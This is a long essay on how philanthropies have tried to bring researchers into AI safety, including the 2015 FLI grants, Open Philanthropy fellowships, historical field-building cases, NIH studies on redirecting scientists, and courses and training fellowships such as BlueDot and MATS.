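The move out of universities is also less complete than it looks. Computer science departments now take AI alignment seriously, after years in which most academics considered it a fringe subject. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have plenty of students who want to work on it.

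## Philanthropic grants to bring AI researchers into safety, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 most people with the skills for technical AI safety research worked in computer science departments, and few of them studied it. Institutes such as FHI could hire only a handful. Two funders tried to bring others into the field by paying for their projects or doctorates where they already worked. The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that Jaan Tallinn co-founded, ran the first competition for such grants that year. Open Philanthropy helped fund it and later started its own programmes.

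Open Philanthropy could draw lessons from earlier donors in a study of eight fields that Muehlhauser published in April 2017. He chose fields that resembled AI safety as the funder saw it in mid-2016 and that had useful written histories. The second requirement probably biased his sample towards successful fields, because few people write histories of fields that never grew. The first AI safety grants had been running for a year and a half by then, so his findings cannot have prompted them. The findings are better evidence of what the funder believed as it expanded.

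### How philosophers took over medical ethics

Muehlhauser studied bioethics most thoroughly. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics in the United States. New questions then arose from heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Doctors mostly did not want to spend time on these questions, so theologians and philosophers took them up.

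Foundations gave these newcomers somewhere to work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped to pay for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When courts and government commissions looked for experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did, and bioethicists had already written the textbook they could use.

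Muehlhauser estimates that all this cost philanthropists and other early funders $10 million to $20 million. He suspects, but is not sure, that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the money, and he thinks the funders "got lucky" in how much their efforts changed. Part of the luck was that American doctors had neglected medical ethics. According to the historian Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, British and Dutch medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. AI safety in 2015 offered a similar opening, since most established AI researchers were not working on it.

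### Economics for lawyers

Law and economics uses economic reasoning, such as weighing costs against benefits, to analyse legal rules. Much of its early success in the United States came from the work of Henry Manne, a law professor and persistent fundraiser. He ran several-week economics seminars for law professors and a similar course for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also set up Olin fellowships, which paid economics students to take a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high proportion, but economists who wanted a law degree may well have been heading for academic careers anyway.

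The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had one, other schools wanted one too. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field between 1985 and 1989. Without adjusting for inflation, that is about as much as Ford had set aside for arms control in 1973.

Other conservative legal projects did badly at first. Donors had paid for regional law firms that relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a regulation suited them. In 1980 a report for the Scaife Foundation criticised nearly the whole effort, and several donors moved their money towards students and long-term intellectual work. Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relied on, also draws a lesson from the successful donors, who mostly trusted their own judgement of the people they funded and avoided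 narrow numerical evaluation. That may be a good way to choose grants, but it makes field-building hard to measure, because a donor's confidence in a grantee cannot show what the grantee would have done without the money.

Muehlhauser says he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he calls his accounts of every field except bioethics impressionistic and more likely to be mistaken.

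### A test of Manne's course for judges

The economists Ash, Chen and Naidu have since tested part of this history much more carefully in *Ideas Have Consequences* (2024), which linked judges' attendance at Manne's course from 1976 to 1998 with appeal-court decisions and a million criminal sentences. For the two-week course, Manne's centre paid for a beachside hotel, invited the judges' families and brought in lecturers such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

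Manne admitted judges in the order they applied. Until the late 1980s more applied than he could fit, so latecomers had to wait for a later session. The year a judge attended therefore depended partly on their place in the queue, which was useful to the economists. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using judges who attended in other years as the main comparison group.

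After the course, appeal judges became 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against the federal agencies that enforce labour and environmental rules. Trial judges sent more of the people they convicted to prison, although the increase was much smaller for drug crimes. The smaller increase fits what they had heard, since Friedman usually began his lectures by arguing for legalising recreational drugs. The appeal judges also used more economic language in their written opinions. This effect faded, but the change in their votes on agencies persisted.

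The queue did not remove every selection effect, because judges still chose whether to apply. In most versions of the analysis, their votes on the agencies were already shifting in the three years before they attended. The shift disappears under some other reasonable assumptions, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that some judges had begun turning against regulation before they signed up. Cao, who studied opinions in federal trial courts, found that law school predicts a judge's use of economic language better than training after appointment does. This fits the fading effect on language but is not evidence about the votes.

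This is good evidence that a short, intensive course can change how established professionals do their jobs, but weaker evidence that one could bring AI researchers into safety. The judges had to decide those cases with or without the course, so it only needed to change how they decided. An AI researcher who moves into safety has to give up a project and face the switching cost.

### Fields that stalled, and ideas with rich friends

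Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that had barely grown. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them, and only about 250 people had undergone it by the time he wrote. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal for tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. Early supporters of both wrote for the public before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields.

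Scientists in neighbouring fields fought back. By one cryonicist's account, specialists in the biology of cold kept cryonicists out of their professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. When the US government launched a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, Drexler had almost no part in it. Muehlhauser thinks these quarrels may have slowed both fields, but he is very unsure. Perhaps the fields stalled instead because scientists had good reason to doubt that frozen people could be revived or that Drexler's machines would work.

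AI safety ran a similar risk in 2015, when *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning the public about AI, and the field had little technical research. The Future of Life Institute handled this better than the cryonicists had, by getting leading AI researchers to sign an open letter in favour of safety research and then asking experts to choose the grants.

Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, is harder to learn from. Its supporters spent decades cultivating academics and journalists, and by 1980 they had an alternative ready to replace failing economic policies. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for their success may have been that their policies benefited large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Corporations also helped law and economics by contributing to Manne's course for judges.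 The same methods might achieve less for ideas that don't make their backers richer.

Two of his other cases suggest that such ideas can still spread. American environmentalism often obstructed business and grew mostly through many small donors. Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, grew with help from the John A. Hartford Foundation, which by 2012 had made 560 grants worth $451 million. That is more than 20 times the highest estimate for bioethics, so the cost can vary widely even if the obvious methods work.

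### The first competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Musk then promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and it set aside $6 million for a first round of targeted grants. About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015). Reviewers invited the best quarter to write full proposals, and 37 teams received grants.

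Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million, perhaps because some awards changed after the announcement.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy at Oxford and Cambridge. Four grants for conferences and education ranged from $69,000 to $180,000. If the total was $7.1 million, that left an average of about $160,000 for each of the other 32 projects, usually spread over two or three years.

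These sums were small partly by design. The institute told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and it capped universities' overheads at 15%. Open Philanthropy spoke to applicants who were thinking of withdrawing because the money hardly justified the work of applying. They stayed in, but other strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly for the same reason. Open Philanthropy thought this might help to explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The field would soon most need researchers skilled in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data and is how companies build today's most advanced AI systems.

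### New recruits and old hands

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), published the same month as Muehlhauser's study, identifies four projects as particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. Another six went to policy and strategy projects, at least some of which would probably have gone ahead too.

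At least a fifth of the awards went to people already committed to the subject, including Bostrom. Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked for money to continue the institute's research on AI systems that accept correction. Katja Grace was already running AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the $49,310 award would help to keep one part-time researcher at work for another year.

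Grants to existing safety researchers do not bring anyone new into the field. They can still be worthwhile, because without the money the researchers might have had to take other jobs, as some of FHI's early staff did.

The most likely newcomers were established computer scientists such as Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, and Manuela Veloso, a past president. Dietterich proposed AI systems that notice when they face a situation their designers did not foresee, then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Veloso wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. These are real safety problems, and they were also respectable topics in computer science, so professors could work on them without losing much standing.

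That overlap made the results hard to judge. Open Philanthropy became more worried about projects that were labelled as safety research but continued "other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". NIAID had faced the same difficulty when microbiologists learned to mention bioterrorism in their abstracts. Small budgets probably made the problem worse. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. That was too little for a professor to rebuild a research group around, but it could easily support work already under way.

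After eighteen months, the 37 teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. These figures show that the recipients were active, but not how much of their research was new and how much was relabelled. Daniel Dewey made most of the judgements about individual projects. He had helped to run the competition, had not examined the projects in depth and had low confidence in his verdicts.

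The competition may have had a larger effect through other funders, because a small private grant programme that changes a government agency's calls for proposals can influence far more researchers than it funds. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that pays for much university research, contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the open letter. Russell, who also won a 2015 grant, argued for including language like the institute's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy could not tell how much of this came from the competition itself.

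Some recipients became leaders of the field. Russell opened his center at Berkeley the following year. Paul Christiano, who won a grant to study how AI systems could act as a human supervisor would want, later led alignment research at OpenAI. But both already cared about the subject in 2015, so their careers do not show that the grants changed their direction.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many of the 37 still work on safety, or an evaluation comparing them with rejected applicants. The competition would have suited such an evaluation because about 40 teams passed the same first review as the winners but lost in the final round. Economists have made this kind of comparison for an NIH training programme.

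### Paying for doctorates

In 2018 Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. It selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term effects of AI central to their research. Applicants did not need to be working on safety already. The figures for the first four classes come from Open Philanthropy and from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their grants.

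| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Approximate cost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | More than 180 | 7 | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | More than 175 | 8 | $2.3 million |
| 2020 | More than 380 | 10 | $2.3 million |
| 2021 | More than 397 | 5 | $1.3 million |

Fewer than 3% of applications succeeded. Including the $1.84 million for the 2022 class, the programme cost about $9 million. By 2021 it offered a stipend of $40,000 a year for up to five years, plus tuition, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021).

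Students this good can usually find funding for a doctorate, and Bergal's notice invited people who already had funding to apply too. The money probably mattered less than the contact with other fellows. Open Philanthropy planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year to discuss their research with others who worried about where AI was heading. It left them to decide which research would do the most good.

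Three of the seven fellows in the 2018 class were already working on problems close to safety. Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make machine learning provably reliable even when someone tries to fool it. Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn without doing damage, and Ruth Fong tried to explain what happens inside neural networks. The other four worked on more general questions, such as how people understand language. One of them, Noam Brown, had built Libratus, the first AI system to beat top players at no-limit poker.

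Brown later joined OpenAI and helped develop o1, a model that spends extra time reasoning before it answers. Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* calls him one of the world's leading researchers on reasoning. In 2026 he was still at OpenAI and gave a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, on how such models improve when they have more time to reason. Brown's best-known work has made AI more capable. A funder hoping to enlarge the safety field would not normally count this as a success, though better reasoning can have safety benefits.

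One career out of seven is weak evidence about the programme, and Open Philanthropy might not call Brown's a failure. Catherine, who worked on the funder's technical AI programme, objected in an online discussion when someone described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, writing that most of them were not. The funder was betting that very able people who thought hard about AI's long-term effects would choose well. Almost any career in AI could fit that aim, so the fellowship's results are difficult to judge.

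Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a fellow in the 2022 class, seems to be a clearer example of someone who stayed in AI safety, but he was already working on how AI systems could learn what people value when he won the fellowship in the fifth year of his doctorate. As with the 2015 grants, some of the best evidence that researchers stay in the field comes from people who had entered it before the funder chose them. The first four classes drew more than 1,100 applications. The unsuccessful applicants would make a good comparison group, but no published study seems to have tracked them.

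### Larger grants and open calls

Open Philanthropy also made much larger grants to individual professors. It gave $5.5 million to start Russell's center at Berkeley, more than three-quarters of what all 37 winners had shared in 2015. A grant of that size can support a group of students for years, so a professor has less need to fit safety into an existing project. It also makes the research depend much more on one person's judgement about which problems matter.

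In February 2025 Open Philanthropy returned to open competition with a call for technical safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million in five months, more than five times the 2015 total, and said it could spend more if it received enough good proposals. The call listed 21 research areas, many of them about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Applicants started with a statement of no more than 300 words. This avoided a problem from 2015, when good researchers had wondered whether applying was worth their time.

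In 2015, a funder that wanted technical safety research had to persuade computer scientists to try an unfamiliar subject. By 2025, it could also fund hundreds of people who already did the work. A larger call for proposals can therefore produce more research without bringing more people into the field. A list of winners shows whether a call brought in new people only if it also records what they worked on before.

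AI companies now compete for some of the same researchers. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* describes a pilot programme that gives people outside the company a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI researchers. OpenAI chose the priority topics, which include testing models for dangerous behaviour and overseeing AI agents. The programme runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, and each fellow is expected to produce a paper, dataset or benchmark by the end.

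## What economists found about redirecting scientists

Biomedicine has studies that compare accepted applicants with rejected ones, which AI safety lacks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept files on the people it turned down, and economists used these files in two studies whose results seem to conflict. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers of Harvard Business School found that changing an established scientist's topic even slightly takes a great deal of money, and that the change does not last. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed young doctors who spent two or three years at NIH and found effects that lasted for the rest of their careers.

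### The price of a new topic

NIH's targeted grants start with a call for research on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The agency typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. Congress requests some of these topics. NIH staff told Myers that they also use the calls to fund topics on which the agency has no active grants, so many calls concern subjects that scientists have neglected.

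To measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work, Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It compares two documents, a and b, topic by topic:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The weight w(j, a) is higher if topic j comes up often in document a, and lower if the topic is common across the literature. Two papers that both discuss dengue fever therefore score higher than two that both mention patients.

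Myers's appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* illustrates the scores with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in monkeys. A project one standard deviation closer to the Zika work would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a project one standard deviation further away would be a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. Most outsiders would consider all of these the same line of work.

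Myers then looked at who applied. About 140,000 scientists could have answered the calls, making more than 20 million possible pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one pair in 1,800. If a scientist passes over a generous call on an unfamiliar topic but answers a smaller one close to their own work, the extra money was not enough to make them switch topics. Myers compared how strongly scientists responded to the money and to how close the topic was to their own work. This let him estimate how much money would make up for a given change of topic.

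He also had to allow for competition, because a generous call attracts more rivals, which makes it less attractive to each applicant. For every scientist, he predicted how many others would apply and assumed the scientist expected that number. With this adjustment, making a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised the chance of an application about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the effect of being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile for closeness.

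A 2018 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a one-standard-deviation change would require a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year. The virologist would need that increase to switch from the dengue trial to the simian virus. Another version of the estimate, in Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, is that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change, more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Because this is an expected sum, a scientist with an even chance of winning would need a possible award of $8 million.

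These figures probably overstate the cost of learning a new subject. They come from a model in which scientists see every call, so anyone who never noticed one counts as having turned it down. The estimate also includes a newcomer's poorer chance of beating specialists, which may deter scientists even when the work would be easy to learn. Changes of 30% are also common in the data, although no ordinary grant pays $4 million for them. Scientists presumably make many of these changes because they have become interested in something else, which costs a funder nothing but may not lead them to the subjects the funder wants studied.

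### What happened to the winners

Applicants who win grants are usually better scientists than those who lose, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be biased. Myers avoided this problem by using the way NIH divides its budget. Panels review applications by scientific subject, but the money comes from institutes that mostly deal with particular diseases, each with its own budget. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has more to spend that year. Myers used these differences to estimate the effect of winning among 4,949 applications to targeted calls, and did the same for 29,488 ordinary applications.

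Winners of targeted grants published more than equally rated applicants who were turned down, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. NIH research grants usually last three to five years, so the scientists seem to have moved away from the topic around the time their grants ended. Myers's year-by-year estimates stop at the fifth year, and some winners may have returned to the topic later.

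Temporary work can still be worth paying for. Myers suggests that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, whose output may have more than made up for the extra cost. That cost was small, since NIH's targeted awards were only about 8% larger than ordinary ones in the same area of research. An agency that wants a vaccine within five years has little reason to care whether its grantees stay in the field afterwards, but a funder trying to build a field needs them to stay. The turnover among anthrax and Ebola researchers after 2001 suggests that NIH's much larger biodefence calls also had trouble keeping researchers.

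Myers points out that funders almost never pay scientists simply to change subjects. He knew of no grant intended only to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, without also requiring results. A scientist who spends the first two years of a grant learning a subject has little to show when it comes up for renewal.

Changing the terms of a grant may not help much either. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked professors at the 150 American universities with the most research funding how they would use a hypothetical grant, and varied its size and length at random. Realistic differences of 15 to 30% changed the chance of a professor choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors offered larger grants were more inclined to expand existing projects, while those offered smaller ones leaned towards trying something less related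 to their current work. A funder who wants professors to start afresh may therefore not achieve it by offering bigger grants.

The professors could spend this imaginary money on any topic, so the survey does not test targeted grants directly. People may also predict their own behaviour badly. But Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters mainly because it affects who applies. This fits Myers's earlier finding that the scientists most likely to answer a call already work on something close to it.

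### Young doctors and the draft

NIH's Associate Training Program started in 1953 with about 15 doctors. It brought recent medical graduates to the agency's campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under senior scientists. They could attend evening courses in basic science, and the programme encouraged them to choose their own research problems. It also counted as military service, which made it extremely popular during the Vietnam War, when the government was drafting doctors. About 20% of eligible medical students applied in 1963, and by some accounts nearly 80% did in 1971. Veterans of the programme later called themselves the Yellow Berets, a self-mocking reference to avoiding the war.

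The draft makes the programme useful for studying steering. Research fellowships normally attract people who already want to do research, but this one also drew doctors who mainly wanted to stay out of Vietnam. Anthony Fauci, who later headed NIAID, was a trainee, and said in 1998 that without the programme, "I would probably be practicing medicine right now" in New York. A year after the 1973 peace agreement, the programme could not fill its places.

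In 2015 an NIH archivist found boxes in the National Archives that held index cards for unsuccessful applicants, whose records historians had thought were lost. Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to trace 3,075 men who had passed a first round of selection and come to Bethesda for interviews between 1965 and 1975. Of these, 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. The economists followed them until 2017, when the youngest was 65.

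The two groups differed before the programme began. The men who attended had published about 1.0 papers on average when they applied, compared with 0.6 for the others, and more of them belonged to a medical honour society (38% against 26%). To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each man's chance of attending from his publications, medical school, planned hospital and other details. They gave extra weight to men whose outcome was unexpected. A man with an 80% chance of attending who did not attend counted five times (1 divided by 0.2), because he closely resembled the men who did. After this weighting, the groups were similar in these recorded details.

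| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| Last job in research | 52% | 30% | 19 percentage points |
| Joined the scientific elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 2.5 percentage points |

Among the men who attended, the economists estimated that the programme raised the share whose first job was in research by about 15 percentage points. Of every 100 trainees, 69 went into research, and about 54 of them would have done so anyway. This is a large effect for a programme that lasted two or three years, and it had not shrunk by the end of their careers. The study's summary describes participants as "twice as likely" to choose a research post, but this refers to the odds, which are the number who did so divided by the number who did not.

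Azoulay and colleagues counted as elite anyone who won a Nobel Prize, joined one of the national academies of science or medicine, or received one of two highly selective kinds of research support. Seven trainees won Nobel Prizes, but none of the other applicants did. After correcting for selection, the trainees' odds of joining the elite were 77% higher than the other applicants'. The correction removed about half of the original gap in percentage points, so a good part of the programme's reputation came from whom it chose.

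The trainees also kept NIH's style of research, which linked laboratory work to the treatment of patients. Among the men who published after their training, trainees wrote more than twice as many basic-science papers as comparable applicants, and about 54% more papers that combined laboratory methods with the study of a disease. Their output of ordinary clinical papers was barely higher.

### How far to trust the comparison

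The weighting can correct only for what was recorded. If the interviewers chose men for ambition or curiosity that never appeared on an index card, some of the estimated effect is due to selection rather than the programme. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge this and considered using the draft lottery, which would have assigned some men to the programme more or less by chance, but medical graduates had already deferred their service and the lottery did not predict who attended.

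The interviewers probably could not see much more than the economists could. Most applicants had never published anything. Harold Varmus, one of the seven Nobel laureates, believed that he got his place because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Research also suggests that interviews are poor predictors of performance. In 1979 the Texas legislature made a medical school in Houston take 50 more students, all of whom it had rejected after interviews, and they did as well as their classmates. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019) likewise attributes the final choices more to the unpredictability of interviews than to hidden talent.

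Azoulay and colleagues also calculated that hidden differences would have to matter at least one and a half times as much as the recorded ones to explain away the results for papers, citations, patents and grants. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out that explanation.

The evidence on research style is a weaker argument against selection. The economists doubt that interviewers could have spotted a talent for linking laboratory and clinical work in people who had done almost no research. But the largest difference was in basic science, and an interviewer could easily have asked which applicants liked laboratory work.

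Men who stayed for three years went on to publish about twice as much as comparable non-attendees, and those who stayed for two published about 50% more. This isn't strong evidence for the training, because NIH didn't decide at random who stayed. The keenest trainees probably wanted to stay, and their mentors probably wanted to keep them.

Most of the men who did not attend got research training elsewhere, and their total training was only about six months shorter. The study therefore compares NIH's training with ordinary training. The effect might well have been larger if the comparison had been with no research training.

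### Are young researchers easier to redirect?

Azoulay and colleagues explain their results partly by what sociologists call imprinting. People go through a sensitive period early in their careers when they pick up skills, contacts and habits of thought that they keep when they move on. If so, a funder should spend its money on students and recent graduates, because established scientists will go back to what they know.

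The two studies fit this explanation. The scientists who applied for Myers's targeted grants had typically won their first major NIH grant nearly eight years earlier, and only a fifth counted as new investigators. Most of the young doctors had not started a research career. But the studies differed in so many other ways that age alone cannot explain their results.

| | Myers | Azoulay and colleagues |
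|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly established scientists | New medical graduates |
| What they received | Money for their own laboratory | Full-time training at NIH |
| Supervision | None | A senior scientist as mentor |
| Outside pressure | Need for funding | The draft |
| What the study tracked | Topic of their papers | Type of job and style of research |
| How long the effect lasted | Four to five years | Whole career |

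The intensity of the support might explain the difference, but its length does not, since a typical NIH grant lasts longer than the programme did. A grantee stays in the same building with the same colleagues and equipment, and may have other grants to work on, whereas a trainee moved to one of the world's best centres of medical research and spent two years among its scientists. The prestige of having been there may also have helped trainees in the job market.

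The difference in what the studies tracked matters even more. Varmus joined a laboratory that studied hormones and later won his Nobel Prize for discovering genes involved in cancer. For Azoulay and colleagues, he is a clear example of a lasting effect because he stayed in research. Had Myers followed him, he would have counted him as leaving his funder's topic. Both studies could be right even if young and old scientists change topics equally readily.

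Research on scientists who change topics also suggests that the early-career explanation is too simple. In a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents, Hill and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same author had cited before. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had on average. This "pivot penalty" appeared at every career stage. It has grown over the past five decades, and it also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic.

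An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of changing topics. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, and raised other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. If work in a new area takes longer to win recognition, for example, an early count of citations would make the penalty look too large. Citations also measure a paper's influence on other researchers rather than its benefit to the world, and a mediocre paper on a neglected danger could do more good than an excellent one on a crowded subject.

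Some people do change course well into their careers. The federal judges who took Henry Manne's economics course voted differently for years afterwards. Myers and Tham describe a 2011 study, also led by Azoulay, of leading biomedical scientists whose grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute were larger and longer than NIH's and had fewer conditions. These scientists were more likely to change direction than comparable NIH grantees, although the institute may have chosen people who were about to do so anyway. In Myers and Tham's own survey, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Young researchers without permanent jobs may be open to new ideas but unable to risk a failure.

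What people have to give up seems to explain these cases better than their age does. The young doctors had few publications, no laboratory to abandon, and military service as their alternative, while the judges kept their jobs. An established virologist who changes topic has far more to lose and has to compete with specialists. Switching usually gets harder with age, which is why early intervention often works better, but a doctoral student four years into a thesis may find it harder to switch than a tenured professor does.

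### From medicine to existential risk

Myers's $4 million estimate does not carry over directly to AI safety or other research on existential risk. One piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a philosopher needs a library and a computer scientist can use most of their existing skills. The average project grant in the 2015 AI safety competition was about $160,000, only 4% of Myers's estimate, but it may have redirected research more than the same sum would have in virology. His finding that scientists prefer calls close to their existing work is more likely to apply to these fields. It would explain why several of the professors who won money in 2015 proposed projects that computer scientists already respected.

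A new field may also be easier to enter because it has fewer established experts to deter newcomers. Myers's appendix cites research showing that when a prominent scientist dies unexpectedly, people from neighbouring fields tend to move into that person's field.

The NIH trainees could keep doing what they had learned because medical schools were hiring people to do it. They finished their training as academic medicine was expanding, and the number of faculty at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. A researcher who left the Future of Humanity Institute in 2022 had far fewer university posts to apply for. When posts are that scarce, training could change what people want to work on but have little effect on their careers.

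The programme's reliance on the military draft is probably the biggest obstacle to repeating NIH's success. The draft brought in able people who would otherwise have done something else, so the training could make a large difference to their careers. Most applicants to a fellowship on AI safety or pandemics have already chosen the subject, and a larger share of those who stay in it would have done so without the fellowship. The NIH applicants were also unusual in other ways. The study covers only men, and the economists came across just two African-American doctors among them.

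Azoulay and colleagues pick out three features that other programmes could copy. NIH reached many trainees before they had done any serious research, put a large number of them in one place, and taught them to work independently instead of carrying out a professor's plans. They cannot tell from the data which of these mattered. They recommend that programmes with more applicants than places plan their evaluation before they start, and they regret that medical researchers, who rely on randomised trials, rarely use them to test ways of funding and training scientists. Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, which had far more applicants than places, could have chosen some of its fellows by lottery from a shortlist and followed everyone on the shortlist.

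## Student groups, courses and training fellowships, 2020 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship took only a few people a year. The funder also paid for student groups, online courses and training fellowships, which reached far more people, and at an earlier stage. In 2025, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave away more than $150 million through its capacity-building team. That is over 20 times the total shared by the winners of the 2015 competition.

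### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal, who works on that team, explains the reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). Someone worried about AI can use a little time to do research or to get an equally talented friend to work on the problem for life. The second choice nearly doubles what the person contributes over a career. People in the field call this the multiplier argument.

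Suppose both friends have 40 working years left. A year of recruiting takes one year away from research, and a friend who joins at the end of it adds 39. The year is well spent if the chance of success is better than 1 in 39.

Those odds look easy to beat, but they depend on the friend being as good at the work as the recruiter, finding an employer and staying in the field. They also depend on the friend not having been about to join anyway, which is the hardest condition to check. And a year of good research may itself bring people in by showing that there is something worth doing, as Bergal acknowledges.

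An obvious objection is that the argument for recruiting works like a pyramid scheme. If every recruit becomes a recruiter, the field grows and nobody does any research. The usual answer is that the argument applies only to the next person to choose, given what everyone else is doing. That is fair, but it means that recruiting stops being the better choice once enough people are doing it, and the argument does not establish how many is enough.

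Bergal thinks the field is far from that point. She believes many of the people now joining organisations such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could help lead a recruiting organisation, and would do more good there. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work, and her job is to fund recruiting. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, told her that people able to lead such an organisation should strongly consider it, but that he did not know how many there were.

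Recruiters also need to know what good research looks like. Someone who has never tried research may send many people into the same unpromising line of work.

### From reading group to job

Adam Kaufman followed the path these programmes are meant to create. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the student AI safety team, where he made most of his close friends. He met Shlegeris at one of the group's retreats and applied to MATS, the training fellowship that began under Stanford's existential-risk initiative. MATS placed him at Redwood, and he took time off from his degree to stay. He still works there.

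Many people start with a course instead. BlueDot Impact, the largest provider, began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Participants read set texts and discuss them in small groups with a facilitator. BlueDot says it had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and that by 2026 it had trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that BlueDot planned to train 100,000 people over four and a half years. It also describes a large gap between such introductory courses and technical work, and presents a 14-week, part-time programme meant to fill that gap for people who can't leave their jobs or families.

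The 2022 course cost about £150,000, or £440 per student, and the organisers offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. When they later looked up what participants were doing, the share working on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%, an increase of 105 people. The organisers thought that only about 20 of them had moved because of the course. The course therefore cost £1,400 for each person who entered the field and £7,500 for each person it had probably brought in. Even £7,500 is very cheap, though it excludes what other programmes spent on the same people.

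MATS is much harder to get into. Fellows spend 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, doing research under a mentor from an AI company, a non-profit or another research group. For the programme starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Technical fellows also get up to $16,000 a month for computing.

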